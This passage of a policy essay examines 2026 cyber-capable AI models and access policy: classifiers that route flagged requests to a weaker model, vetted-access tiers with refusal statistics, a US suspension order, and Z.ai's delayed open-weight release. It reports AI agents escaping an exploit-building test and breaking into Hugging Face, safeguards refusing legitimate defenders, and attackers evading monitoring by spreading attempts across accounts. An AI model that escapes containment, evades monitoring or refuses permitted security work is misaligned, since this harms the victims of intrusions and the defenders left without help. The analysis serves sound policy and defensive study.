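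Withholding and vetted access overlap. Project Glasswing was itself a form of vetted access, so Anthropic also had to decide how many defenders to let in and what to offer everyone else.

### Blocking requests from the public

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as too risky, the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 and the user is notified. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

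Most of the people whose sessions the classifiers flag are probably honest. Suppose one session in 1,000 belongs to an attacker and the classifiers flag 5% of sessions. In 100,000 sessions, they would flag 5,000, but at most 100 of those could belong to attackers.

Better classifiers can only partly solve this, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone planning to attack it. Fable 5's classifiers block ambiguous requests, and SecurityBrief UK reports that they do so more readily than earlier models' classifiers.

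SC Media and AISI report that safeguards on closed models have slowed skilled testers but not completely stopped them, while safeguards on open-weight models have barely hindered testers.

An attacker who gets around Fable 5's blocks still leaves a record. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate such cases. Anthropic can then improve the blocks or close the account.

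Anthropic might not have been able to do this safely in April. When it released Fable 5 in June, it said it had spent the past few months making the safeguards strong enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, and no known disaster followed. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. But GPT-5.5 was much worse at building exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most, so its release is weak evidence that Anthropic could have done the same.

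### Checking who is asking

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the automatic blocks on OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits:

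| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue access makes almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refuses them. Blue access is meant for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. A defender who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable needs Red access, and before August the model refused even Red users about four times in ten. OpenAI designed this test, which measures whether a model complies, not whether the exploit works.

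Vetted access could give a criminal who passes as a security researcher far more help than the public gets. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and makes users sign legal statements. Since 1 September it has also required individual users to log in with a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal. Criminals already sell access to other people's AI accounts.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic divided its next pair of models in a similar way, with Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners.

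Neither vetting nor withholding protects against accidents at the developer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their ability to build exploits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June restricted a model that was already in use. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest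 AI models*.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5. On 26 June the government allowed a small group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

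The order probably did little to stop attackers. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, but only vetted users had it. Attackers who had been using Fable 5 could switch to other public models, and a new one, GLM-5.2, was released on 16 June (CAISI, 2026). For 15 days, anyone could download GLM-5.2 while Anthropic's customers couldn't use Fable 5.

The order did give the government some leverage. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before others pointed them out. Anthropic also added a classifier for the problem Amazon had found. According to gmagazine, the classifier wrongly blocked more routine coding and debugging, so the dispute still affected honest users after the model came back.

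Companies also had little warning of what the government would object to. SecurityWeek notes that President Trump had signed an executive order on vetting the risks of AI models only ten days earlier. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. The US government can at least restrict every American developer at once, which no company can do by withholding its own model. But the government can't take back an open-weight model from another country.

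### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai combined several of these policies when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company gave selected partners early access, planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, and added systems to screen requests. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open-weight release for safety reasons.

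Most of these protections work only while people use the model through Z.ai. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it couldn't control how people used the parameters once they were public. For attackers who run their own copy, the policy's main effect was therefore the two-week delay.

Two weeks is long enough for many users to install an existing fix, but usually too short to find a flaw, write a fix and distribute it. Researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. Open-source maintainers fixed about three of the flaws Anthropic reported per day, and at that rate they would have fixed about 40 more in two weeks.

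A longer delay would have helped defenders more, but it would have hurt Z.ai most, since its rivals could have released their own models first. The delay was also Z.ai's last chance to change its mind. In one month, people downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times from its Hugging Face page, which also lists 37 compressed versions and three that people have trained further. One person can download a model many times, so the number of users is probably much smaller, but there are far too many copies to recall.

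### The defenders left out

Security leaders objected to the Commerce order within days. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift it. Nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best models from people racing to fix flaws, while attackers could use other models. Many of them work for companies that sell security products and would benefit from better models.

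SC Media reported that Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, criticised the letter for contradicting itself. The signatories said that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same work as Fable 5. If so, defenders could have switched to those models too. Korman also pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos 5 even before the order.

The best answer to Korman is that attackers and defenders need different abilities. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could demonstrate that a flaw was real, but only the Mythos models could turn that demonstration into a complete automated attack. Defenders often need only the demonstration, so a public model that stops there helps them more than it helps attackers. However, Stamos acknowledged that a demonstration can also serve as a blueprint for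 an exploit. If Kimi 2.7 really was as good as Fable 5 at demonstrating flaws, the order deprived defenders of convenience more than ability, except for the partners who lost Mythos 5.

Z.ai argued more broadly against restricted access, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on a few companies that sell closed models. Z.ai competes with those companies, but Hugging Face's experience supports the argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards kept American models from helping it investigate, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a model that nobody could block.

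Price also matters to small teams. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

But Z.ai could have scanned projects and sold cheap access without releasing the parameters. Only some defenders need their own copy, for example because they can't send confidential data to another company or can't risk losing access during an investigation. Hugging Face might have managed with a closed model if it had already had vetted access. A programme that approves defenders before an emergency could therefore meet much of the need Z.ai described, if it accepts small organisations and answers quickly.

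Bruce Schneier was more concerned about specialised software. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on Schneier on Security in April, he argued that models work best on code similar to their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably worse at examining factory controllers, medical devices and the software of regional banks, and Anthropic's staff and large partners often lack the knowledge to make up for this. An attacker who knows such a system well could combine that knowledge with the model to find flaws the partners missed.

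Withholding stops that attacker too, as long as it lasts. So Schneier's point is mainly an argument for giving specialists access before a comparable model becomes public, and he called for access for academic researchers and experts in particular fields. Without that access, those systems get little protection from the head start.

The usual reply is that fixing the most widely used software first protects the most people, and Schneier agreed that giving the makers of that software early access was sensible. Suppose a browser has a billion users, and its maker would have fixed nine of its ten flaws without the restricted model. Finding the tenth still protects a billion people, far more than finding ten flaws in a program that 100,000 patients depend on, even if that program's maker would have found none of them.

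The number of people affected doesn't measure how much each could lose. A failed medical device can kill someone, unlike most browser attacks. Large companies can also pay for long searches with public models, which small manufacturers may be unable to afford. These are good reasons to reserve some vetted-access places for specialists, but not to leave out browser makers.

### If earlier models are good enough

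If critics are right that attackers can do nearly everything they want with earlier models and more search, Fable 5's safeguards have a design weakness, because the classifiers pass risky requests to one of those models, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Opus 4.8 could trigger most of the flaws but built far fewer exploits than Mythos Preview. Passing requests to Opus 4.8 therefore protects much better against building exploits than against the steps that come before that.

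If attackers have good substitutes, vetted access wouldn't keep much from them either, but it would still be useful because it stops safeguards from blocking defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. In that case, those refusals do more harm than good.

Monitoring could still work well on closed models, old or new, and search may even make attackers easier to catch. In the invented example with two models, an attacker needed about 150 attempts with the frontier model and 1,500 with the fallback for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the attacker, the company would catch an attacker using the frontier model about 14% of the time and one using the fallback about 78% of the time. Attackers can reduce the risk of being caught by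 spreading their attempts over many accounts, which is one reason for companies to check identities even on older models.

None of this helps against someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private computers. Strict monitoring of closed models may also push attackers towards open-weight ones. Switching could slow them down while open-weight models are worse, but by September GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at browser exploits.

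Faster patching helps protect against attacks that use any model, including one that nobody can monitor. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits check findings and write patches for open-source maintainers instead of only sending them reports. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. The accepted patches equal about 24% of the findings, compared with about 12% of the reports in Anthropic's much larger open-source programme by November. Supplying patches may not explain the whole gap, because the projects and flaws differ, and accepted patches still have to reach users' machines.

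OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups that include local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The subsidy could reach many of the defenders Project Glasswing left out. But if it mainly funds more searching for vulnerabilities, maintainers will get more reports than they can handle, as they did from Anthropic.
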